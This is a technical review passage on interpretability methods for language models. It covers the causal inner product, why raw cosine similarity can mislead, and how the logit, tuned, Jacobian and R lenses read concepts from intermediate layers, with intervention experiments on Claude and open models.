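where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary, $c$ and $c'$ are output-space directions, and $a$ is the context-space direction that belongs to $c$. In the toy model, suppose $\Sigma$ has variances of 4 and 1 and no correlation. The ordinary cosine between the gender and language directions is 0.6, but their causal inner product is (2 × 2)/4 + (1 × −1)/1 = 0. The formula for $a$ turns (2, 1) into (0.5, 1), the vector that changed only gender.

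A change of coordinates can also make the two kinds of direction coincide. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts a constant vector from every unembedding vector and multiplies the result by a matrix $A$, then multiplies every final activation by the inverse transpose of $A$. This leaves all output probabilities unchanged. In the toy model, halving the first entry of the unembedding vectors and doubling the first entry of the activations turns both gender vectors into (1, 1). The language direction becomes (1, −1), at right angles to them, so in these coordinates the ordinary inner product is the causal one.

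The formula depends on strong assumptions. Every concept has two values, and the output word shows which one applies. Separable concepts must be uncorrelated for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. The derivation also requires as many mutually separable concepts as the vectors have entries (4,096 for LLaMA-2 7B). Even then, it leaves one positive number per dimension undetermined. Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing them. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al., 2025) later extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal".

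In LLaMA-2, most of the 27 concept directions were nearly orthogonal to each other under the causal inner product, but related ones, such as the verb forms, were not. The French–Spanish direction separated passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the gender direction did not. For the prompt "Long live the", adding the context-space gender direction made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five.

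The right angles are the weakest part of this evidence. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) report in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the same right angles appear almost everywhere, including where they should not. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ amounts to "whitening" the vectors, which rescales them so that all directions have equal variance, and Lee and colleagues note that whitening can make even random vectors nearly perpendicular. This objection applies less to the test with "queen" because that test measures a change in the output. But the theory, like the log-odds identity, covers only the last layer.

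The ordinary inner product still often works tolerably well. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because gradient descent tends to produce vectors for independent concepts that are almost perpendicular under this inner product.

### How a raw cosine misleads

Most researchers use the ordinary cosine without any such correction. One problem is that activations tend to share a large common component. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) cites work showing that activations can occupy a narrow cone, where even unrelated tokens have high cosine similarity.

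Two activations can have a high cosine similarity and still produce opposite predictions. For example, the final activations (20, 1) and (20, −1) have a cosine of 0.995. If two tokens have unembedding vectors (0, 3) and (0, −3), the first activation makes the first token about 400 times as likely as the second, and the other activation reverses those odds. The shared 20 dominates the cosine but has no effect on the prediction. Subtracting the average activation, (20, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1.

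The common component also affects scores along a concept direction. If $m$ is the average activation, then $h\cdot c = m\cdot c + (h-m)\cdot c$. For a given concept, $m\cdot c$ is the same in every context, so it cannot change how the inner products rank contexts. But $m\cdot c$ differs between concepts, so it can make the wrong concept rank first within a context. Centring the activations therefore matters most for the ranking claim.

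A few very large entries cause a similar problem. Suppose two activations of 4,096 numbers both have 100 in one entry, while their other entries are unrelated and about 1 in size. Their cosine is about 10,000/14,095, or 0.71, because of that single entry. Scott and colleagues call such entries "rogue dimensions", a term from earlier work. The usual remedy is to standardise each entry by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Whitening also removes correlations between entries, but it makes unrelated vectors look perpendicular by construction.

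Cosines also depend on scales that training leaves arbitrary. For example, doubling one gain in the final normalisation and halving the matching column of the output matrix changes no logit, but it generally changes the cosines between the activation and the unembedding vectors. Moving the gains into the output matrix removes this particular ambiguity. According to Scott and colleagues' summary, *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) makes the more general point that cosines between learned vectors can be opaque or even arbitrary, depending on how the model was regularised (the penalties on its weights during training). Yao and colleagues show that the problem is worse inside attention, where a model compares "query" and "key" vectors. Many changes to the queries, with matching changes to the keys, leave the model's behaviour intact,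 so cosines among keys depend on which of many equivalent sets of weights training happened to produce.

Plain inner products from different layers are not directly comparable, because activations generally grow in length from layer to layer. This growth is exponential, according to work that Panickssery and colleagues cite.

Even a sensible direction and measure give noisy scores for individual tokens. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored tokens and image patches in a version of Llama that handles text and images. In a photograph of a dog in a car mirror, the direction for "person" scored fairly high on the dog. In one image dataset, an average of only about 40% of the patches that showed a concept scored above 98% of the patches that did not, even at the best layers.

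The highest scores were much more reliable, and most images that contained a concept had at least one patch in that top range. Using only those scores to detect concepts raised F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, by up to 14 points. Including scores from below the top 5–10% made detection worse. So a sound way to detect a concept is to compare each score with the same direction's scores on material without the concept, and to trust only those that are clearly higher.

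### What alignment correlates with

Many early claims about alignment relied on heat maps. In 2023, Panickssery and colleagues coloured each token of a Llama 2 7B Chat response by the cosine similarity between its layer 13 activation and a steering vector. When a user asked for help hacking a friend's Instagram account, "I cannot help" and "I strongly advise against" in the response scored positive on the refusal vector, while the words describing the hack scored negative. These heat maps show selected examples without error rates, and they cover words already in the text rather than the model's prediction of the next word.

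In a larger test, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) used alignment to measure the concept content of text. They took 2,000 sentences from company reports and news for each of three topics: environmental, social and governance matters. Expert annotators had labelled whether each sentence concerned the topic. The researchers scored the sentences with linear probes and with cosine similarity to concept vectors, using four open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. They also asked each model directly whether the sentence concerned the topic, and divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

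The probes beat the models' own answers in all 12 combinations of model and topic, by an average of 6.1 percentage points of accuracy. They also beat the best single concept vector in all 12, by 4.3 points. Hazenoot and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information missing from the answers. That is plausible, but the comparison is uneven because the probes were trained on 1,000 labelled sentences, while the models answered without any. Some of the probes' advantage may come from learning the annotators' criteria. On governance, a classifier that used only word and phrase counts reached 85.6% accuracy, against 86.4% for the best probe.

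They also tested whether the scores track how much of a text is about a topic. They assembled ten-sentence paragraphs, varied how many of the sentences were on the topic, and computed the rank correlation between that number and the score. Depending on the model and topic, the correlation was 0.82 to 0.93 for probes that averaged over all tokens, and 0.41 to 0.83 for cosine scores averaged over five concept vectors. This is good evidence that alignment can measure the content of an input.

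The broadest evidence on output probabilities concerns surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) reports results from earlier work that measured the cosine similarity between a word's vector and the average vector of the words before it. The correlation between this similarity and surprisal was −0.48 for GPT-2 and either −0.46 or −0.61 for GPT-3, depending on the set of word vectors. Words similar to their context therefore tend to be more probable, but the squared correlations show that similarity alone accounts for only 21% to 37% of the variation in surprisal.

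Part of this link could come from word frequency, because common words tend to have vectors similar to many others. With one set of word vectors, Michaelov and colleagues found a correlation of nearly 0.7 between a word's similarity to the context and its log frequency. They therefore predicted the models' log-probabilities jointly from word frequency, the word's probability given the previous four words, and its similarity to the context. Similarity still had an effect of its own in every model family they tested, from early in training onwards.

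These studies used static word vectors, which are the same in every context, so they are only indirect evidence about activations. Their results are also consistent with the Paris text, where "Paris" is very similar to its context but "is" follows because of grammar, which a measure of topical similarity largely misses.

Scott and colleagues directly compared activations at words with two meanings, such as "bank" in "The bank of the river was muddy" and in "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". They used about 240 to 260 such pairs in each of three models. The cosine distance between the two activations (1 minus their cosine) peaked in the middle layers and then fell. For words with unrelated meanings, it fell from 0.22 to 0.17 in GPT-2 Small, from 0.55 to 0.48 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.63 to 0.42 in Qwen2.5-32B. But the next-token predictions they computed from each layer kept diverging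 and differed most in the late layers.

The late activations were more alike than the middle ones but far from identical. In Llama, the late cosine distance was 0.48, compared with 0.19 for the same word in reordered sentences such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The researchers kept only pairs for which the model's predictions differed, which guaranteed some divergence at the end. This selection did not guarantee that cosine distance would fall, so the fall shows that two activations can become more similar by cosine while their predictions move apart.

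The activations (20, 1) and (20, −1) behave in the same way, in that the prediction depends on the small part that lies along differences between unembedding vectors. In a second experiment, Scott and colleagues swapped the activations between the two contexts. In late layers, about 95% of the ten most likely tokens then matched the context that the activation came from. This is almost inevitable close to the output, because the final activation determines the probabilities, but it confirms that the activations still carried the difference between the meanings. The study computed cosines without centring the activations and did not test whether a linear probe could still separate the two meanings in late layers.

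## Reading intermediate layers with the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

The log-odds identity applies to the activation that leaves the last layer. An activation from layer 20 of a 32-layer model still has twelve layers to pass through, so comparing it with the output vocabulary requires a substitute for those layers. A lens replaces them with a simple map, then applies the model's own output matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. The three lenses in common use rest on different assumptions about the layers they skip.

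### The logit lens: nothing in between

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, puts nothing in place of the skipped layers. It applies the final normalisation and the output matrix $W_U$, whose rows are the unembedding vectors $u_t$, directly to the activation at layer $\ell$:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)).$$

The logit lens can approximate the model's output because each layer only adds to the residual stream. The final activation is $h_\ell + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the sum of everything the later layers add, and the logit lens leaves out $\Delta$. Apart from the rescaling in the normalisation, its log-odds for token $i$ against token $j$ are therefore wrong by $(u_i - u_j)\cdot\Delta$. This error is often small near the output and grows at earlier layers, partly because the later layers have more to add and partly because they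 move information from one direction to another. An early activation may contain the right concept along a direction that the output matrix does not read.

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the Hugging Face site, applies the logit lens to Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lens ranks "been", "not" and "a" highly at first. "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

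*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises earlier findings that the logit lens is biased in early layers and fails on BLOOM and OPT, two families of open models.

### The tuned lens: a trained correction

Belrose, Furman and colleagues designed the tuned lens in 2023 to fix this mismatch. They kept the output matrix but put a trained correction in front of it. Barez and colleagues write it, without the final normalisation, as

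$$z = W_U(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell),$$

where the matrix $A_\ell$ and the constant vector $b_\ell$ are specific to the layer. Training adjusts both so that the lens's probabilities $q$ come as close as possible to the model's final probabilities $p$ on ordinary text. The measure of closeness is the KL divergence, $\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$, which is zero only if the two distributions are the same. If the model gives two tokens 90% and 10% and the lens gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.37.

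The tuned lens relies on the assumption that one matrix and one constant per layer can approximate the combined effect of all the skipped layers. Its training rewards any pattern in the activation that correlates with the final output, whether or not the later layers use it.

### The Jacobian lens: an average derivative

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens replaces the skipped layers with their average response to small changes in their input.

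To build it, one takes a prompt and considers the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. A small change to one entry of this activation passes through the later layers and, through attention, also reaches later positions. If adding 0.01 to the fifth entry raises the ninth entry of some final activation by 0.03, the derivative for that pair of entries is 3. The table of derivatives for all pairs of entries is called the Jacobian. There is one such table for every position $t$ combined with every position $t'$ at or after it. The lens matrix is the average of these tables over positions and prompts. With $L$ for the last layer,

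$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\;t\,\le\,t'}{\text{average}}\;\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

The lens multiplies an activation by this matrix and then treats the result as the logit lens would:

$$\text{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

Gurnee and colleagues computed each $J_\ell$ by averaging derivatives across 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to the model's training data. For a model with activations of 4,096 numbers, each $J_\ell$ has about 16.8 million entries. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, they took the derivatives of the second-to-last layer's activations rather than the last layer's, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the word lists. With only ten prompts, the Jacobian lens beat the logit and tuned lenses in their tests.

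If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. Otherwise, it assumes that one matrix works for every prompt, although a network's derivatives vary from prompt to prompt. It also assumes that the effect of a small change can be scaled up to the whole activation.

*U-Space* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in language models, explains that averaging over generic contexts makes a token's direction reflect the model's general disposition to express the concept, rather than the concept's role in one prompt. Because the average also covers later positions, a high score does not mean that the word should come next. In the Gemma example, the Jacobian lens shows "spiders" from layer 21 and ranks it first in layers 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens first shows "spider".

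### A lens score is an alignment

All three lenses measure how well an activation aligns with one vector per token. The score of token $t$ in the Jacobian lens, before normalisation, is the inner product of $u_t$ with $J_\ell h_\ell$. Moving the matrix to the other side gives

$$u_t\cdot(J_\ell h_\ell) = (J_\ell^\top u_t)\cdot h_\ell = v_t\cdot h_\ell.$$

Each row of the matrix $W_U J_\ell$ is a concept direction for one token at layer $\ell$, and $v_t$ is the row for token $t$. The other two lenses give concept directions in the same way.

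| Lens | In place of the skipped layers | Direction for token $t$ | Constant added to its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | nothing | $u_t$ | none |
| Tuned | trained map $A_\ell h + b_\ell$ | $A_\ell^\top u_t$ | $u_t\cdot b_\ell$ |
| Jacobian | average derivative $J_\ell$ | $J_\ell^\top u_t$ | none |

The choice of lens can change how tokens are ranked. Suppose the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 1) for "Lyon", and the activation at a middle layer is (0, 1). The logit lens gives "Paris" a score of 0 and "Lyon" a score of 1. Suppose also that the later layers, on average, add twice the second entry to the first. The Jacobian lens then uses the directions (1, 2) for "Paris" and (0, 1) for "Lyon", so "Paris" scores 2 and ranks above "Lyon", which still scores 1.

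The normalisation divides all scores for an activation by the same number $s$, so it doesn't change their order. (Any gains can go into the output matrix, as at the last layer.) In the lens's own probabilities, the log-odds of token $i$ over token $j$ are therefore $(v_i - v_j)\cdot h_\ell / s$. The same warnings about cosines and about comparing contexts apply here as at the last layer.

Unlike at the last layer, the probabilities a lens gives at an intermediate layer are not the model's own. How well alignment at layer 20 predicts the output depends on how well the lens substitutes for the layers it skips, which only experiments can determine.

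### The best predictor finds the fewest hidden steps

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, first measuring how well each one matched the model's next-token probabilities at each layer. The tuned lens was the best at every depth, as expected from its training. The Jacobian lens was the worst through most of the network, with a higher KL divergence from the model's output than even the uncorrected logit lens.

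They then tested how well the lenses find concepts that the model uses but does not output. They wrote six sets of prompts, each of which required an intermediate concept that was neither in the prompt nor the predicted next word. The sets covered two-step factual questions, rhymes, misspelt words, arithmetic, foreign-language prompts, and passages that hint at something without naming it. A lens counted as recovering the concept at $k$ if the concept was among its top $k$ tokens at any layer, and they combined the results for many values of $k$ into one score.

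The Jacobian lens had the highest score on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on the two-step questions and the hinting passages and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on the rhymes and the hinting passages. In those two sets, the next token at the point of measurement was a line break or a full stop, so a lens that predicts the next token provided no useful information.

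That detail also shows that the comparison is biased against the tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's next word. By design, the right answer was never that word. The results show that a lens can get better at predicting the output while getting worse at finding intermediate concepts, so they don't make the tuned lens a bad instrument. For instance, on a prompt about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the network's depth onwards, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

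To test whether the model uses these concepts, Gurnee and colleagues also removed the activation's component along each lens's direction for the intermediate concept. On the two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output probabilities about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing either of the other two. KL divergence measures any change, including damage unrelated to the concept. Coordinate swaps, which test for a specific new answer, also succeeded more often with the Jacobian lens in all three sizes of Claude tested. Barez and colleagues conclude that the two older lenses are of little use for interventions, which seems too strong if removing their directions has about half the effect.

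In the first third of the network, the tuned and logit lenses' directions had a cosine of about 0.9, but the two lenses gave very different probabilities. Almost all of the difference came from the tuned lens's constant $b_\ell$. Without it, the probabilities were nearly identical. In these layers, the tuned lens predicts the next token better because it adds the same correction in every context, for example by favouring common words, and not because its concept directions are better.

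### What the scores show at each depth

Jacobian lens scores mean different things at different depths. Gurnee and colleagues measured 25 evenly spaced layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found three regions, with boundaries at about 38% and 92% of the model's depth.

Before 38% of the model's depth, the lens's top words are mostly noise. To tell noise from content, the researchers used excess kurtosis, which is high when a few tokens score far above the rest and stays near zero in these layers. The lens directions also lie within a small part of the activation space, so the lens can distinguish few concepts.

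Between 38% and 92% of the model's depth, the lens shows abstract content. Its top word tends to persist across neighbouring positions, which a prediction of the next token would not do. About 25 lens directions are active at a typical position. Together they explain at most 10 percentage points more of the activation variance than the same number of random directions would, so the lens does not describe most of an activation.

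After 92% of the model's depth, the lens predicts the next token. The share of positions at which its top words include the model's most likely next token is near zero in most of the early layers, rises slowly through the middle layers and jumps in the last few. All three lenses agree in those last layers because they have few layers left to skip.

The change can come very late in the network. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) fitted a Jacobian lens to Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Working backward from the last layer, they counted how many layers in a row had the actual next token as the lens's top token. The average over six sets of prompts was 0.94 layers. This count somewhat understates how well the lens reads the model's prediction, because the actual next token is often not the one to which the model gave the highest probability.

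The two boundaries are approximate. Gurnee and colleagues note that the transition is more gradual in some models and that sampling only 25 layers makes it look more abrupt than it is. *U-Space* does not use these boundaries and always reads at two-thirds of the model's depth, for example layer 40 of 60.

All these measurements use the Jacobian lens, so the first boundary might be a property of the lens rather than the model. To check this, the researchers replaced a country's name in ordinary sentences with a mixture of two countries' input vectors, and measured how far the resulting activation was from each of the two pure versions. In early layers, the activation's position between the two matched the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, it was usually close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at some threshold. This test doesn't use a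 lens, so something in the model does change at that depth, though earlier layers may still contain readable concepts.

### Ranking ten candidates

In the most direct test of the ranking claim in middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. They used 14 categories with ten candidate answers each. They applied the Jacobian lens in three middle layers at the token just before the answer, and compared the candidates' lens scores with their next-token logits using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and −1 if one reverses the other.

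The two orders were typically highly correlated, and the correlation rose towards the end of the middle region. This is compatible with the finding that the Jacobian lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token, because the two tests make different comparisons. The category test compares only ten sports, at the one position where the model is about to name a sport, whereas the next-token test compares the whole vocabulary at every position in ordinary text, including the many where the next word is "the" or a comma.

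Even there, a high rank correlation leaves room for the wrong winner. For ten candidates it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{10\,(10^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between candidate $i$'s two ranks. If the lens exchanges the first two candidates and gets the other eight right, $\rho$ is still 0.99. So the test supports a limited form of the ranking claim: among rivals of the same kind, just before the model chooses one, better alignment tends to go with higher probability. It does not establish that the best-aligned concept is the most likely next word.

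### The averaged Jacobian as a regression

It is not obvious why an average of derivatives should be a good way to read an activation. In August 2026, Yan and colleagues offered an explanation. They define $f(h)$ as the average of the final activations at the current and later positions, given the activation $h$ at layer $\ell$, and look for the straight-line approximation to $f$ with the smallest average squared error. Ordinary least squares gives its slope as

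$$W^* = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

They then show that if activations follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution, $W^*$ equals the average Jacobian. The argument is easiest to follow for a single number $h$ with density $p$, mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Integration by parts turns the average derivative into

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = -\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[f(h)\,\frac{p'(h)}{p(h)}\right].$$

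For a Gaussian, $p'(h)/p(h) = -(h-\mu)/\sigma^2$, so the right-hand side is the covariance of $f(h)$ and $h$ divided by the variance of $h$, which is the slope from regressing $f(h)$ on $h$. This is a case of Stein's lemma.

If $h$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative of $f(h) = h^3$ and its regression slope on $h$ are both 3. The same function illustrates the two errors that Yan and colleagues identify. The first comes from curvature, since even the best straight line leaves 40% of the variance of $h^3$ unexplained for this Gaussian $h$. The second comes from activations that are not Gaussian. If $h$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, a line with slope 1 fits $h^3$ perfectly, but the average derivative is still 3.

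On Qwen3-8B, both errors were larger in layers further from the output, which fits the noisy readouts of early layers. The researchers estimate the total error by adding the squares of the two. This is exact only if the activations vary equally in all directions and without correlation, because the second term compares two slopes rather than the resulting predictions. The researchers tested only this model and describe the work as in progress.

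The Jacobian lens also lacks a constant term, which matters for output probabilities. Even with perfectly Gaussian activations, it uses only the slope of the least-squares fit and omits the constant vector $\mathbb{E}[f(h)] - J_\ell\,\mathbb{E}[h]$. Through the output matrix, this vector would add a different amount to each token's logit, so omitting it can change which token ranks first. The tuned lens includes such a constant, which accounted for its whole advantage over the logit lens in early layers. The missing constant is probably one reason why the Jacobian lens predicts the next token so badly.

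If the averaged Jacobian is nearly a regression slope, as in the theorem, the Jacobian lens should find similar concepts to the tuned lens, which is also a kind of regression. They differ partly because the tuned lens predicts the next token, while the Jacobian lens averages over all later positions. But non-Gaussian activations may matter just as much. Suppose one entry of the activation is 1 when the text is about Mars and 0 otherwise. The later layers preserve this entry, which gives "Mars" a final score of 1, and they also give "red" a score of 3 whenever the entry is above 0.5. A regression over many texts reproduces both scores, so for a text about Mars it ranks "red" first, in agreement with the output. The derivative of the score for "red" is zero at both 0 and 1, because a tiny change at either value does not cross the threshold. The Jacobian lens therefore gives "Mars" 1 and "red"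 0, so it shows the concept already in the activation but misses the one that the later layers compute from it.

In this example, the Jacobian lens is useful precisely because of the departure from the Gaussian case. Real networks have smoother steps than this, but an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests the same conclusion. They built a third kind of direction, the "template lens", from average activations just before the model would say a given word. By Stein's lemma, it should approximate the Jacobian lens, but it sometimes jumped to the final answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does.

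Yan and colleagues also examined which pairs of positions contribute most to the average. A small share of pairs makes up most of the total size. Many of these pairs connect a position with itself or a close neighbour, and others involve a few special positions that affect, or depend on, many others. With the lens built from all pairs, an intermediate concept was in the top ten at an average of 18.7 combinations of layer and position. Using only the largest 20% of pairs raised this to 22.1, although it did not help on two-step questions. Using only each position's effect on itself gave 17.1. On this model, effects on later tokens therefore contribute less to finding intermediate concepts than the lens's definition might suggest.

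### Missing words and unreadable early layers

Each of these lenses has one direction per token, so the vocabulary limits what it can show. In a scenario about blackmail, the Jacobian lens gave only the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues tested 126 multi-step prompts whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long, and found that the share of concepts in the lens's top ten fell sharply as the number of tokens increased.

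The template lens, built for about 12,700 whole words, did about equally well at every length, but its link to the output is weaker than the Jacobian lens's. At the last layer, a Jacobian lens reproduces the next-token ranking exactly, since no layers are left to skip. Even at that layer, the template lens had the word the model was about to write in its top ten only 67% of the time, counting only words in the lens's vocabulary.

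A word list also leaves out how concepts relate. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" appear in one list, that does not show whether the model has linked the number to the animal. Gurnee and colleagues also found positions where the top words made no sense to them. They do not know whether these words come from noise, from concepts without a one-token name, or from real content that they failed to recognise, and they have not measured how often such positions occur. This is a serious gap for anyone who uses a lens to audit a model. A word at the top of the list is a reason to investigate, but nobody yet knows how often such a word is a false alarm.

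Outside commentators have mostly accepted the main findings, with reservations. *J-Space* points out that neighbouring words, translations and word fragments make the lists redundant or ambiguous, and that the lens can miss information the model holds in a form that is not ready to be put into words. It also summarises a commentary by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who see strong evidence that some of the model's information is available for flexible use, as consciously accessible information is in people. Their judgement concerns the role of these representations and would not make a lens score a better predictor of the next word.

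Other researchers have tried to improve the Jacobian lens, which uses one matrix per layer for every context. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the eight matrices with fitted weights.

Blank, Bhatia and Nanda tried to reduce the noise in early layers with *R-lens*, published in August 2026. They suspected that errors build up as the derivatives pass back through many layers, so they changed how the calculation treats three operations and kept the rest of the method the same. *R-lens* holds constant the scale of each normalisation and the nonlinear factor inside each MLP. Where an MLP multiplies two quantities, *R-lens* splits the credit between them. Ordinary derivatives credit each factor of a product $ab$ with the full $ab$, which counts the product twice.

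They tested both lenses on several open models, using five kinds of prompt similar to Anthropic's. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models, but on all the others it found more of the intermediate concepts, and its lead grew with model size, up to DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 284 billion parameters. It also found them in earlier layers. At the word "Jordan" in a sentence about the sport that Michael Jordan plays, "basketball" appeared at layer 4 with the R-lens and at layer 20 with the Jacobian lens. On 30 two-step questions, removing the R-lens directions reduced nearly all models' accuracy much more than removing the Jacobian lens directions did, which suggests that the models use what the R-lens finds.

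The changed calculation improves the readings but no longer gives true derivatives, so an R-lens score does not estimate how a small push would change the output, and the least-squares theorem does not cover it. The results are still good evidence that early layers contain concepts that the Jacobian lens fails to read. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda worked with open models, while the 38% boundary comes from Claude, so it is not known how much of Claude's apparently empty first third is an artefact of the lens.

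## When the most aligned concept is not the most likely output

In the middle layers of a language model, the word that a lens ranks first is often not the word the model writes next. Some of these mismatches are lens errors. In other cases, experiments that change the activations show that the model does represent the top-ranked concept but uses it for something other than the next word. A single mismatch refutes the ranking claim as a general rule, but only a systematic pattern of mismatches counts against the correlation claim. The intervention claim fails wherever pushing an activation towards a concept doesn't raise the concept's output probability.

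### A step on the way to the answer

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8" when given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The Jacobian lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests whether the model uses "spider" to reach "8". The test is a coordinate swap, which exchanges "spider" for another animal in the activation and leaves the rest unchanged.

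Let $v_a$ be the lens direction for "spider" and $v_b$ the one for "ant". The researchers find the multiples $c_a$ and $c_b$ that bring $c_a v_a + c_b v_b$ as close as possible to the activation $h$. They then exchange the two multiples, which gives

$$h' = h + (c_a - c_b)(v_b - v_a).$$

Suppose the directions are (1, 0, 0) for "spider" and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "ant", and the activation is (3.6, 0.8, 5). The activation is 3 times the spider direction plus 1 times the ant direction, plus a remainder of (0, 0, 5). Swapping the two coefficients and keeping the remainder gives (2.8, 2.4, 5). The inner product with "ant" rises from 2.8 to 3.6, and the one with "spider" falls from 3.6 to 2.8. Ordinary steering would add some of the ant direction and leave the spider coefficient unchanged. The swap also doesn't require choosing a strength, because the size of the change depends on how much more "spider"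 than "ant" the activation contained.

When Gurnee and colleagues made this swap at every token position, the model's answer changed from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant. They repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, each time replacing the hidden concept with a random substitute from the same category. The answer that fitted the substitute became the most likely output in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

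Swapping an intermediate concept such as spider took effect earlier than swapping the answer directly, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the spider swap doesn't work by bringing in the answer itself. If it worked because the spider direction contained a little of the direction for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

An arithmetic example shows this more clearly. For "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens on Opus 4.5 shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. On Sonnet 4.5, replacing "42" with "63" made 70 the top answer (63 + 7), and replacing "21" with "63" made it 133 (63 × 2 + 7). In both cases, the model did the remaining steps using 63 as the intermediate result.

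The ranking claim is false here, since "spider" ranks high in the middle layers but the model outputs "8". It is less clear whether the intervention claim holds. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer to "6", but the published results don't show whether the word "ant" also became more likely. When the task is to name a concept, the same kind of swap does change the name given. After the model had chosen "Soccer" as its sport, a swap to "Rugby" made it answer "Rugby", and across 14 categories such swaps brought the new item into the five most likely outputs 88% of the time. So the effect of a push towards a concept on the output depends on what the prompt asks the model to do with that concept.

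A better direction for "spider" would detect the spider more reliably, but the next word would still be "8". The choice of direction does matter for interventions. Gurnee and colleagues built a difference of means for each hidden concept in 90 two-step questions. They split it into a combination of 25 Jacobian lens directions, which made up roughly 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping only the lens part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the much larger remainder. When the researchers also held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. An activation can therefore align closely with a difference of means mainly through a component that has little influence on the answer.

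Some apparent mismatches between alignment and output probability arise because the researcher counts too few tokens as expressing the concept. Asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Sonnet 4.5 answers 大 ("big"), while the lens also shows the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Alignment with the concept is high, but its output probability is low unless 大 is counted along with the English words. Swapping the English directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长 ("long"), so the English directions do affect the Chinese output.

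### A thought held while copying

In the next experiment, the aligned concept is unrelated to the text the model is writing. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the Jacobian lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers, and "lemon" was sometimes near the top. In the last few layers, the top entry changed to "edly", the fragment the model wrote next. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, the top words at the same fragment went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven".

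This result counts against the correlation claim as well as the ranking claim, because alignment changed a great deal while the output stayed the same. The model copies the same text, with the same next token, whether or not it has the extra instruction. The target concept almost never ranked first in the lens at any layer or position without the instruction, but it ranked first somewhere in a substantial share of trials with it. Larger models tended to show this more often. A detector that used the lens score to predict mentions of fruit would give false positives here.

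A direction that better predicted the next word would also rank "edly" first in the middle layers, but it would no longer pick out the fruit. The copying experiments did not include an intervention on the fruit direction, so they don't show whether "orange" affects the model's later output.

The lens also doesn't show the held concept at every token. In another test, the researchers told the model to concentrate on both citrus fruits and farm animals. Words for both appeared at "ook", but words for neither appeared at "on". When the model was given a concept and an arithmetic problem instead, the two tended to appear at different tokens. When one was among the top ten words, the other was too only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that paired separate prompts. Reading a single token could easily miss something that the model represents a word or two later.

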